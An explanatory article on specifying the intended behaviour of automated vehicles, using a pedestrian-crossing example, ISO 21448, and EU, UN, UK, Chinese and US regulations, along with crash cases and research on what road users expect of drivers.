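# Specifying safe intended behaviour for automated vehicles from scenarios, law and societal expectations

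## What a behaviour specification for an automated vehicle contains

A behaviour specification for an automated vehicle is a written, consistent set of requirements stating which manoeuvres the vehicle may perform in traffic and under which conditions. Engineers need it to build the vehicle, and testers need it to judge whether the vehicle drove correctly. The vehicle carries an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions without a human driving.

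If a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb beside a marked crossing in a town, an approaching automated car seems clearly required to stop and let them cross. It is less clear whether the car must stop if the same pedestrian stands ten metres nearer to it, away from the markings but still facing the road. A human driver decides in a moment, from the pedestrian's age and posture, the speed of the traffic and a sense of what people do on that street. The developer of an automated driving system (ADS) has to decide in writing, long before the car meets this pedestrian.

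Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) worked through both versions of the crossing in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. An adult away from the markings might reasonably wait for the car to pass, while a child might walk out believing that they have right of way. Passengers could prefer a car that stops only when a collision is imminent, whereas pedestrians could expect it to slow down early. Whoever writes the specification has to pick some assumptions over others, and Salem and colleagues mainly ask developers to record the choice where somebody can later challenge it.

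### Scenes, manoeuvres and domains

Engineers describe traffic in scenes and scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the signs, the weather and everyone present. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle whose behaviour is being specified.

A manoeuvre is what the ego vehicle does between one scene and the next. It includes all the possible paths that share one intention, so "stop before the crossing" covers both gentle braking from far off and firm braking from close by. Salem and colleagues build each manoeuvre from a lengthwise part (start, stop, follow the desired speed, follow the vehicle ahead) and a sideways part (keep lane, change lane, pass). At the crossing, this leaves two candidates, which are to keep the lane and either stop or carry on at the desired speed. In other scenarios several manoeuvres may be acceptable, and the specification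 should give criteria for comparing them.

The target operational domain is the set of real conditions in which the makers expect the vehicle to operate, for example the streets of one town with its fog, roadworks and school traffic. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a given ADS, and it might leave out the fog because the cameras do not work well enough in it. An ODD therefore depends on the technology. Salem and colleagues prefer to start from the target operational domain because they want a specification that presupposes no particular technical solution, so that how the car must behave towards a pedestrian, for example, does not depend on its sensors. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes the ODD and the behaviour specification as documents that constrain each other in practice and that developers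 revise repeatedly.

### From a need to a target behaviour

A stakeholder need is an expectation as people or laws express it, and it is often vague. For example, German traffic law requires drivers to let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use the crossing. A court can interpret "foreseeably", but an engineer cannot test against it until someone states what the car has to detect and how it has to respond. A stakeholder requirement states the need in these engineering terms, clearly enough to verify.

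Salem and colleagues add two terms. *Norm behaviour*, such as "give way to people who intend to cross", is the behaviour that legal, societal and ethical needs call for in general, with any contradictions unresolved. *Target behaviour* is the behaviour required in one particular scenario after someone has interpreted and reconciled those needs, such as "with a pedestrian at the kerb beside the markings, keep the lane and stop before the crossing". Separating the two helps to document assumptions, because the specification's writers must state the conditions under which their resolution of a conflict between needs holds.

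A finished specification thus holds a good deal more than a list of commands. The entry for the crossing would record:

- the conditions, such as the signs and lines that make the crossing valid and the positions of car and pedestrian;
- the manoeuvres open to the car under those conditions;
- the assumptions that link the two, for instance that a person standing close to the markings intends to cross;
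- the paragraph of law, court decision or other source behind each requirement.

### The same crossing at three levels of detail

A lawyer and an engineer can discuss "a pedestrian near the crossing", but a simulator can't use that phrase as input. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three kinds of scenario description, because the stages of vehicle development need different levels of detail. Experts who look for hazards need ordinary language, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of numbers, and a test needs exact values so that someone can repeat it.

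A functional scenario describes the situation in words from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range, and can add probability distributions or conditions that relate parameters to each other. A concrete scenario has one value from each range. For example, a car follows a truck round a motorway curve. The logical version allows lane widths of 2.5 to 3.75 m and curve radii of 300 to 900 m, and expresses "follows" as the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. The concrete version has 3 m lanes and a 500 m radius, with the truck at 80 m and the car at 60 m.

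The pedestrian away from the markings can be treated the same way. The figures here are illustrative and assume a street with a 50 km/h limit.

| Element | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | approaches the crossing | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance from ego vehicle to markings | near the crossing | 10–80 m | 45 m |
| Distance from pedestrian to markings | between car and crossing | 0–15 m, and less than the car's distance | 10 m |
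| Walking speed of the pedestrian | about to cross | 0.5–2 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Lane width | ordinary town street | 2.75–3.75 m | 3.25 m |

In the concrete scenario, the car is 35 m from the pedestrian's line of travel. At a steady, fairly comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s², it stops in about 21 m, ignoring reaction time. If the car instead drives at 50 km/h and is 25 m from the markings, both values still within the ranges, the pedestrian is only 15 m ahead. Stopping in time then takes about 6.4 m/s², which is hard braking. The functional description is identical in both cases, and a requirement that says only "stop" does not distinguish between them. Somebody has to address the difference once values are specified, perhaps by requiring the car to approach crossings more slowly.

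Ten values for each of the five parameters give up to 100,000 concrete scenarios for this one street. Menzel and colleagues mention systematic ways to pick representative values, such as testing at the edges of each range, but concede that these do not establish how much testing gives meaningful coverage. To turn a concrete scenario into a test case, testers must also add the behaviour expected of the car, and they need the specification for that.

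Specification usually begins at the functional level because it has to start before the system design exists. Salem and colleagues kept their whole worked example at this level and left the step to parameter ranges as an open problem.

### Three explanations for one collision

If the car hits the pedestrian, the cause may be a fault, such as a failed brake controller or a loose cable. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with such faults in electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the intended function is safe as long as the equipment works.

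A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour although nothing has broken. For example, the camera might not pick out a dark coat at night, or the software might classify a pedestrian as a signpost.

Or perhaps the sensors detected the pedestrian, the software classified the person correctly, and the car drove on because its specification required it to stop only for people beside the markings. The vehicle then did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. Engineers call this gap a specification insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it (here, the pedestrian's position) a triggering condition. ISO (2022) gives simpler examples, such as cruise control with an incompletely specified following distance, or a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. Salem and colleagues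 derived their first set of rules for the crossing step by step from the traffic code, and those rules let the car drive into the pedestrian who stood away from the markings.

Only this last failure, a specification insufficiency, is the responsibility of the people who write behaviour specifications, and better brakes or cameras will not fix it. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024), from a German research project coordinated by Bosch and BMW, distinguishes the behaviour that society and the law require, the behaviour that engineers specify, and the behaviour of the finished vehicle on the road. A specification insufficiency is a gap between the required and specified behaviour, whereas broken parts and poor perception make the vehicle's real behaviour differ from what was specified.

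In January 2022, Tesla recalled up to 53,822 vehicles because their software was designed to do something that a stop sign forbids, according to NHTSA (2022). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, which Tesla filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a "rolling stop" function that took a car through an all-way-stop intersection without a complete halt. The function operated only if the driver had enabled it, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), visibility was sufficient, and the system detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Together, these conditions and the manoeuvre they permitted form a small behaviour specification. No component had failed, and Tesla knew of no collisions. The software was not an ADS, however, and Consumer Reports describes it as a driving assistance system.

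Fatal crashes seldom result from poor perception alone or from gaps in the specification alone. In March 2018 a test vehicle with Uber's developmental ADS killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 115 m from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The ADS detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. These errors suggest poor perception, but the investigators also wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2019), that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". When the system determined, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking just to reduce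 the severity of the crash and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The failure to consider jaywalking pedestrians and the braking rule are gaps in what the developers specified, and the first may also have contributed to the classification errors.

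Complications like this are a good reason to examine the behaviour before the cause, as Nolte and colleagues recommend. In their example, a car drives along a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to slow down in time. An analyst can identify this behaviour and set the goal of preventing collisions with pedestrians without knowing whether the electronics, sensors or specification would be to blame. The analyst then looks for causes and, in this case, finds that the specification omitted hidden areas from which a pedestrian might emerge. The remedy is to add such areas to the description of the surroundings and to require that the car can respond to pedestrians it cannot yet detect.

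### What ISO 21448 requires and what it leaves open

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard for both performance and specification insufficiencies. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but was inadequately specified or performs inadequately. According to ISO, how much risk counts as unreasonable depends on the moral concepts of the society concerned.

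Under the standard, developers must look for specification insufficiencies that could lead to hazardous behaviour and evaluate their effects. They must also keep the specification and design traceable, so that readers can follow each requirement back to its source and forward to its tests. If a court rules that pedestrians a few metres from the markings also have priority, engineers can use a traceable specification to find the assumption that is now false and every test that depends on it.

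The search will miss some insufficiencies. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain how the standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A team can write target behaviour for the known ones in advance, but has to discover the unknown ones in testing or in service first.

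ISO 21448 does not, however, explain how to specify behaviour. Salem and colleagues criticise it for this, and Galbas and colleagues say more bluntly that it gives initial guidelines but refers to no method that industry could apply. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so they had an interest in finding a gap. But Patel and colleagues, who reviewed 51 papers on the subject, also note the lack of standardised conditions for specifying the intended function. ISO now lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

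### Who writes the specification, and in what order

Writing the specification requires several professions. Lawyers interpret the traffic code and related court decisions, safety engineers look for scenarios in which the specified behaviour could cause harm, and systems engineers turn the result into technical requirements and report back when a manoeuvre is not feasible. In Salem and colleagues' project, the lawyers and engineers used what they called facts, such as "a valid crossing is present", as a shared basis for their work. Lawyers need these facts to decide whether a rule applies, and engineers need them to connect the car's surroundings with a manoeuvre.

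The team collects what the law requires and what road users expect, then derives manoeuvres for each scenario and writes the rules in a form that a computer can check. It decides which rule takes priority when two conflict, compares the resulting behaviour with an acceptable level of risk, and sets pass or fail criteria for the tests. Once the vehicle is in service, the team looks for evidence against its assumptions and corrects the specification.

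## Collecting what the law requires

The law on pedestrian crossings is spread across several kinds of documents. Vehicle approval rules specify what a manufacturer must demonstrate before putting a vehicle on the market. The road traffic code sets out drivers' duties. Courts interpret those duties in individual disputes, and ministries publish guidelines on how to interpret them. Product liability law determines whether the manufacturer has to pay when the car injures someone.

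These sources can differ on what a driver should do at a zebra crossing. In Great Britain, a driver has a legal duty to give way once a pedestrian has moved onto the crossing. Rule 195 of the Highway Code, the government's guidance for road users, states that duty with the word "must" and adds that drivers "should" also give way to people waiting to cross. Ignoring a "should" is not an offence in itself, but under the Road Traffic Act 1988 a court may count it against the driver. A developer who collected only the binding duties could therefore specify a car that doesn't give way to people waiting to cross.

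### Approval rules that refer to the traffic code

Approval rules used to cover brakes, lamps and steering, and left driving to the traffic code. An ADS is a vehicle part that does the driving, so approval rules now have to cover driving too. They do this largely by referring to existing traffic law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires that the ADS "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". This makes every traffic code in the EU a source of product requirements, and the manufacturer has to work out what each code requires of an ADS.

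The regulation covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking without a driver (automated valet parking). Many of its requirements are as broad as those of a traffic code. The ADS must drive at safe speeds, keep appropriate distances and anticipate what pedestrians will do, including hidden ones. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the ADS may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD and the acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is too much. In setting these criteria, it must take into account any available accident data and the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles.

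One of the few numerical limits is that the combined horizontal acceleration of vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers must not exceed 2.4 m/s² where no specific traffic rule applies. If a small shuttle bus of this kind is travelling at 40 km/h, 35 m from the pedestrian who stands away from the markings, it can stop within the limit in about 26 m, ignoring reaction time. At 50 km/h and 15 m away, it cannot stop before reaching the pedestrian without exceeding the limit. The Commission accepts higher values in emergencies, but a developer who doesn't want to rely on that exception has to slow the shuttle to about 30 km/h by the time it is 15 m away.

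The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. ISO 21448 defines it in terms of the moral concepts of society. An engineer who copies "free of unreasonable risk" from one document into the other therefore changes its meaning, so the specification should state which definition applies.

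*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the earlier regulation with effect from 24 March 2026 and made the rules for valet parking much more specific. A car that parks itself may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of driving. This absolute duty is realistic mainly because the car moves so slowly. In one of the prescribed tests, another vehicle drives past as the automated car is about to pull out of its parking space, and the automated car has to give way. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to.

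In 2022, the EU limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission chose valet parking as the first use to exempt from this limit, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) covers valet parking in vehicles produced in unlimited series.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted rules for ADS under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (document WP.29/2026/137) falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 (document WP.29/2026/139) under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the first vote was unanimous and that 13 countries,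 including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add the same rules to the 1998 agreement.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the text on 30 July 2026. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of the notification. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, roughly a month after the vote, but the notification is the legal document.

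The GTR has no comparable date. It became a global regulation with the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of the text, and a party that finds it cannot must explain why in writing.

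Both texts require the manufacturer to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, complies with traffic rules, and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at Covington, explains that the manufacturer does this in a safety case, a structured document of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. An authority or a designated assessor then reviews it. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

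The rules leave a lot open, including the human standard itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for official guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept for comparison. Under the proposal, the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, taking national differences into account, and no single approach counts as better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same clause with different specifications for the same crossing. The comparison also differs for a car that already has an EU approval, because the EU's definition of unreasonable risk uses manually driven vehicles in general, including those with careless drivers, whereas the UN standard excludes careless drivers by definition.

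### Britain, China and the United States

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how an authorised vehicle behaves while its automation is engaged, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of legal terms. With some exceptions, the human in charge of the vehicle does not commit an offence if it drives badly during that time, but the entity faces civil sanctions and can lose its authorisation.

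The Act also requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the statement in June 2025. The full authorisation regime is not yet in force, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, so developers cannot yet look to authorisation decisions to learn what the principles mean in practice.

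China has gone further towards official tests. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for automated driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) reports that a system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and must not pose unreasonable risk to other road users. The authorities review the company's safety management and audit its safety file, and a third party tests the vehicle in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The standard covers systems whether or not they need a human ready to take over, but excludes automatic parking.

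A separate Chinese standard would test compliance with traffic rules. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the draft went out for public comment on 3 September 2026. This online guide was compiled with language models and carries a warning that it is not authoritative. A draft revision of the road traffic law would make such a test a condition of market access. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* summarises a method with 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria that China presented to the UN. If the final standard resembles this method, a developer in China would have to match the authorities' interpretation of many rules, with less room for its own.

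The United States has no federal safety rule in force for ADS. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, announced plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, after robotaxis had driven through construction zones and failed to stop for school buses. A behavioural competency is an ability a vehicle needs in order to behave as specified, such as responding to a pedestrian. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA will first ask for public comments and wants to finish before President Trump's current term ends. Morrison wants objective tests, so that manufacturers can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". This approach is nearly the opposite of the UN's, although the United States voted for the GTR.

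Until then, state traffic codes mainly govern behaviour on American roads, and states differ even on who is responsible under them. Florida's traffic code treats an engaged ADS as the vehicle's operator. Texas does too, but generally issues the ticket to the vehicle's owner or to the company with the commercial authorisation.

| Source | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires of behaviour | What it leaves to the manufacturer |
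|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted 24 June 2026; due in force at the end of January 2027 | No unreasonable risk, compliance with traffic rules, at least the safety of a competent and careful driver | How to apply the human standard; the arguments and evidence in the safety case |
| UN GTR No. 26 | Adopted 24 June 2026; no direct effect until countries put it into national law | As in Regulation No. 185 | As in Regulation No. 185, unless national law adds detail |
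| EU 2022/1426 | In force, amended March 2026 | Traffic rules of the country of operation, safe speeds, anticipation; a few numerical limits | ODD boundaries, acceptance criteria, interpretation of national codes |
| EU valet parking rules (2026/481) | In force since 24 March 2026 | At most 30 km/h; no collisions in the direction of driving; giving way in set tests | Speed for the site, safety distance, smallest road user to detect |
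| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted; full authorisation regime not commenced | Safety principles aimed at the level of careful and competent drivers | Detailed behaviour, for which the authorised entity answers |
| China GB 44721-2026 | Published; in force 1 July 2027 | At least the safety of a competent, attentive driver; no unreasonable risk; requirements for particular scenarios | The safety file and its supporting evidence; the separate traffic-rule test is still a draft |
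| US federal rules | Rulemaking announced; no ADS safety rule in force | Nothing specific yet; state traffic codes apply | Nearly all detail, within state law |

### Why traffic codes are hard to use as requirements

Developers still have to read the traffic code under all of these approval rules. Legislators wrote traffic codes for people, so some duties make no sense for a machine. Singapore's technical reference for automated vehicles, TR 68, states that the rule to check the rear-view mirror before changing lanes does not apply to them. The car still has to detect what is coming up behind it, so the engineer has to specify that purpose instead of the mirror check.

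Other rules apply to the car but use terms that have no measurable definition. The German crossing rule, section 26 of the traffic code, refers to the pedestrian's foreseeable intention and also allows drivers to approach only at "moderate speed", without giving a figure. A developer who writes 25 km/h into the specification has interpreted the law, and another developer might defend 35 km/h on a wide street with a clear view. The interpretation also has to vary with the scenario, because a moderate speed on the wide street may be too fast outside a school. Salem and colleagues cite an industry report, ISO/TR 4804, which contrasts such rules with simpler ones like the meaning of a stop sign.

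Requirements must also cover the law's exceptions, and some are harder to specify than others. The German crossing rule's exemption for trams is easy to write down. But under the 1968 UN convention on road traffic, an authorised official's instructions take precedence over signs, signals and road markings, so a requirement to stop at every red light is incomplete until it covers a police officer waving the car through. The car then also needs a way to tell an officer from a bystander who is waving, a distinction the red-light rule doesn't mention.

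The codes also differ between countries, even within the EU. In France, drivers must give way to a pedestrian who is lawfully crossing any road or clearly shows the intention to do so, whether or not there is a marked crossing. Pedestrians must use a crossing if there is one within 50 m. A pedestrian ten metres from a crossing therefore has no such priority, but would have it on a street with no crossing nearby. In Germany, a pedestrian on a street with no crossing nearby would generally have to wait for a gap in the traffic. An automated shuttle crossing the Rhine between Strasbourg in France and Kehl in Germany would need different target behaviour on each side.

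These differences remain under common approval rules. The European Commission states that its regulation leaves member states free to regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate in traffic. Similarly, mutual recognition under the 1958 agreement saves the manufacturer a second approval for the vehicle but does not remove the duty to follow the local traffic code.

### The case for open terms

Lawyers have a good defence of the phrase "moderate speed", which engineers tend to see as a defect in the law. A court applying an open term can take conditions such as fog and nearby children into account, whereas any fixed limit will permit some dangerous driving and forbid some harmless driving. If the German legislature replaced the phrase with a limit of 30 km/h, driving at 30 km/h on a foggy morning with children on the pavement would be legal but far too fast. On a broad, empty street with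 one adult in plain view, 33 km/h would be illegal even if the driver could stop comfortably.

Open terms also let old traffic laws cover vehicles and situations that legislators could not have listed in advance. For example, a duty to approach a crossing at moderate speed applied to electric scooters and automated cars as soon as they arrived, without amendment.

The drawback is that a developer has to decide what counts as moderate years in advance and for thousands of cars at once, while a court decides after the event, with the facts in front of it. If the developer misjudges the word, every car with that software repeats the mistake wherever the same conditions occur, whereas a human driver makes it once. Authorities and developers can also disagree about rules that look simple. In 2021, San Francisco and a robotaxi developer disputed whether the company's cars could legally stop in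 certain places to pick up passengers.

Some developers have therefore asked for an official digital version of the traffic code. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland considered the idea in 2018 and thought such a code might be desirable but would be extremely difficult to produce. Regulators have since kept using open terms in rules for engineers, such as "competent and careful" in the UN texts and "appropriate distances" in the EU regulation. Like the people who write traffic codes, they can't foresee every design or every street.

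The lawyers seem right about the law, but engineers can't build or test a vehicle using only the word "moderate". Both positions can hold if the law leaves the term open and the specification defines it for each scenario and gives the reasons. The developer then bears the risk that a court will later disagree.

### Court decisions and official guidelines

Court decisions are the best evidence of what an open term means, but a judge usually decides whether one person drove acceptably on one occasion, and assumes human eyesight and reaction time. If a court excused a driver who needed a second to react to a child, that doesn't excuse an ADS that could have braked sooner. The formal weight of a decision also varies. English courts have to follow the decisions of higher courts. In Germany, an earlier judgment generally does not bind other courts in later cases, though it would be reckless to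 ignore the country's highest civil court.

Official guidelines are easier to use because their authors write in general terms and look ahead. The UN rules are about to get one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the responsible working party sent the text to WP.29 for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. The document will not be binding, but it can settle practical questions, such as what it means to drive in "real time". *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the November draft expressly allows an ADS to combine sensor data with contextual information such as maps.

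### Product liability and the need for records

An approval certificate may not protect a manufacturer from a claim by an injured person. Under product liability law, liability typically depends on whether the product was defective, and a specification insufficiency can be a defect. If the car hits the pedestrian who stood away from the markings, a claimant's lawyer will ask why the developer assumed that such people wait.

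China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on such cases on 7 September 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, victims can bring product liability claims against manufacturers and sellers if a vehicle defect caused the crash. Courts may also order companies to hand over true and complete event records if they need them to establish the cause. Those records show what the car did, but a court would also need the specification to find out what the car was supposed to do and why.

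The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and allows a court to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

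This is a strong reason for traceability, separate from the requirements of ISO 21448. A developer with a traceable specification can produce the traffic rule, its interpretation and the evidence behind the assumption about pedestrians. The same records may also help the claimant, for example if they show that a safety engineer objected and nobody replied. Writing less down for that reason, as some companies may be tempted to do, seems unwise under the new directive, because a manufacturer with no records has little evidence to rebut a presumption of defect.

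### Choosing the sources and recording the choice

The team first has to decide which sources count as binding. The approval rules and traffic codes of every country in the target operational domain clearly do, as do court decisions that lower courts have to follow. Guidelines are formally optional, but a team that departs from one should record its reason, since a court may ask for it. The team should also collect drafts and adopted rules that are not yet in force, because development takes years and a car designed today for the EU or Japan may well need approval under Regulation No. 185.

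Who interprets the law depends partly on which rules apply. For valet parking in the EU, the approval authority decides what counts as a pass. China may soon have an official test for traffic rules. Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer proposes an interpretation and the authority reviews it. Where nobody has official responsibility, a sensible order is to look for a court decision, then a published guideline, then a written answer from the relevant country's road authority. The opinion of the company's own lawyers comes last, because the company has an interest in the result. In practice, many entries will rest on that opinion alone, and the record should show this.

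An entry for the British zebra crossing could look like this. The interpretation and the dates of the decision are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Need | Give way to people waiting to cross |
| Source and version | Highway Code, Rule 195, as revised in January 2022 |
| Where it applies | Great Britain |
| Legal weight | Guidance; the binding duty begins when the pedestrian moves onto the crossing |
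| Interpretation | A person "waits" if they stand within 1 m of the kerb beside the markings and face the road |
| Interpreter | Company lawyers, with a safety engineer, 3 November 2026; no court decision found |
| Rejected alternative | Give way only once the pedestrian steps onto the crossing |
| Review | When the Highway Code changes, a relevant judgment appears or the authorisation regime commences |

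The version of each regulation matters because its requirements can change. Anyone who read the EU regulation in February 2026 would have missed the valet parking rules that took effect in March. The UN rules will change as well. In November 2026, the EU and six countries, including China, Japan and the United States, asked for authority to prepare amendments to both UN texts. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives January 2029 as the latest target for the final drafts, when a car approved in 2027 would still be in use.

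## Finding out what road users and the public expect

An automated car can follow every rule in the traffic code and still drive badly. It might wait at a clear junction until the drivers behind lose patience, or stop in the only lane a fire engine can use. People expect drivers to be courteous and predictable, keep traffic moving, make way for emergency crews, leave crossings free, and treat pedestrians and cyclists fairly. Traffic codes cover only some of these expectations. Most require drivers to give way to an ambulance with its siren on, but hardly any would tell a driver to take another street because a building is on fire a few blocks ahead. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a human driver might do so anyway. A robotaxi that does not recognise the fire will drive on and may get in the crews' way.

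Not all of these expectations concern safety. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, call behaviour "safety-centric" if it directly affects the probability of an injury, and "socially-aware" if it has no clear or immediate connection with one. Leaving space when passing a cyclist is safety-centric, while letting another driver out of a side road is usually just polite. Courtesy can be dangerous. If a car on a road with two lanes in each direction stops to let a pedestrian cross, it may hide that person from a driver in the next lane. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accept that good driving may be discourteous, but hold that it must always be safe.

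### Drivership and its three types of expectation

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call good driving behaviour "Drivership" and define it by what road users expect of each other, whether the driver is a human or a machine. They borrow two types of expectation from social philosophy and add a third.

An empirical expectation is a belief that people *will* behave in a certain way, usually because they have done so before. Many drivers speed, so a pedestrian expects some of them to. A normative expectation is a belief that people *ought* to behave in a certain way, such as by driving at a safe speed, using the posted limit as a guide. A furtherance expectation is a belief about what drivers *could* do to improve road traffic.

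All three can apply to one event. After a minor collision on a freeway, people may expect from experience that one driver will flee and the other will stay where the cars hit, but they think both ought to pull onto the shoulder. Researchers and police officers might prefer both drivers to take the next exit before stopping, if the cars still run, because this causes less congestion and lowers the risk of a second crash. If enough people agree, leaving the freeway becomes a normative expectation too. In other cases, nearly everyone now follows the norm. In the United States, 98.8% of children under one travelled in a car seat in 2021.

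Drivership rests on normative expectations that society shares and that a vehicle can physically meet. The average passenger car needs about 40 m (132 feet) to stop from 60 mph, and a record-setting sports car needed 26 m, so nobody can reasonably expect a car to stop in 23 m. Expecting 38 m is feasible, but a car that took 53 m would fall short of what people think it should do.

Normative expectations can be unsettled or even harmful. People disagree about whether drivers should talk on hands-free phones. And if insurers charge more for frequent hard braking, drivers may conclude that they should not brake hard, although doing so often prevents a collision. The definition also favours majorities, since Fraade-Blanar and colleagues count only norms that most of the target population follows. A specification built this way could easily omit a blind pedestrian's need for a car to stop in a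 consistent place, unless the law or some other source adds it.

To assess Drivership, the paper proposes expert judgement combined with behaviour reference models, which are computable descriptions of how a good driver would act. It describes two:

- NIEON stands for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. Researchers fit the model to recordings of attentive, sober people responding to real traffic conflicts. They then put the automated system into the same conflicts in simulation and compare its responses with the model's.
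- Surprise measures how far a car's behaviour departs from what other road users would have predicted. A car that slows steadily towards a crossing and then speeds up 15 m before it would score badly, even if it hits nobody.

Both models deal with responding to conflicts or not causing them. For other qualities, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite scattered attempts at measurement, such as using jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) to measure smoothness, and find no agreement on which qualities matter most. For compliance with traffic rules, they suggest combining scenario tests with monitoring on the road, and permitting certain events at a low rate. A benchmark based on ordinary drivers would be too lenient. Requiring a perfect record would penalise a car that broke a rule to avoid a crash or obey a police officer.

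Four of the seven main authors work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, and the others at universities. This matters most where the paper connects Drivership with risk, arguing that a risk can be reasonable even if a severe collision results, provided the driver behaved properly. Courts often treat human drivers similarly, so the position is defensible. But it gives a company a strong interest in how "properly" is defined, and one of the Waymo authors, Johan Engström, also led the work on NIEON. Somebody outside the company should check both the benchmark and the car's score against it.

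### Whether safety means more than avoiding injury

ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury, and ISO 21448 adopts its definitions of risk and safety. By August 2023, emergency crews in San Francisco had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, up from 55 earlier that month. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these incidents had injured anyone. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation. Stopping reduced its risk of a crash but increased the risk to people waiting for the emergency crews.

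Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, conclude that the definitions are too narrow. They would treat safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of reducing a total amount of risk. They define a loss as any adverse outcome, including harm to society at large, and risk as the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to the people concerned. Patterns matter because a total can hide them. For example, if automated vehicles cut all road deaths from 100 to 50 but raised pedestrian deaths from 10 to 20, a constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule out this result despite the lower total.

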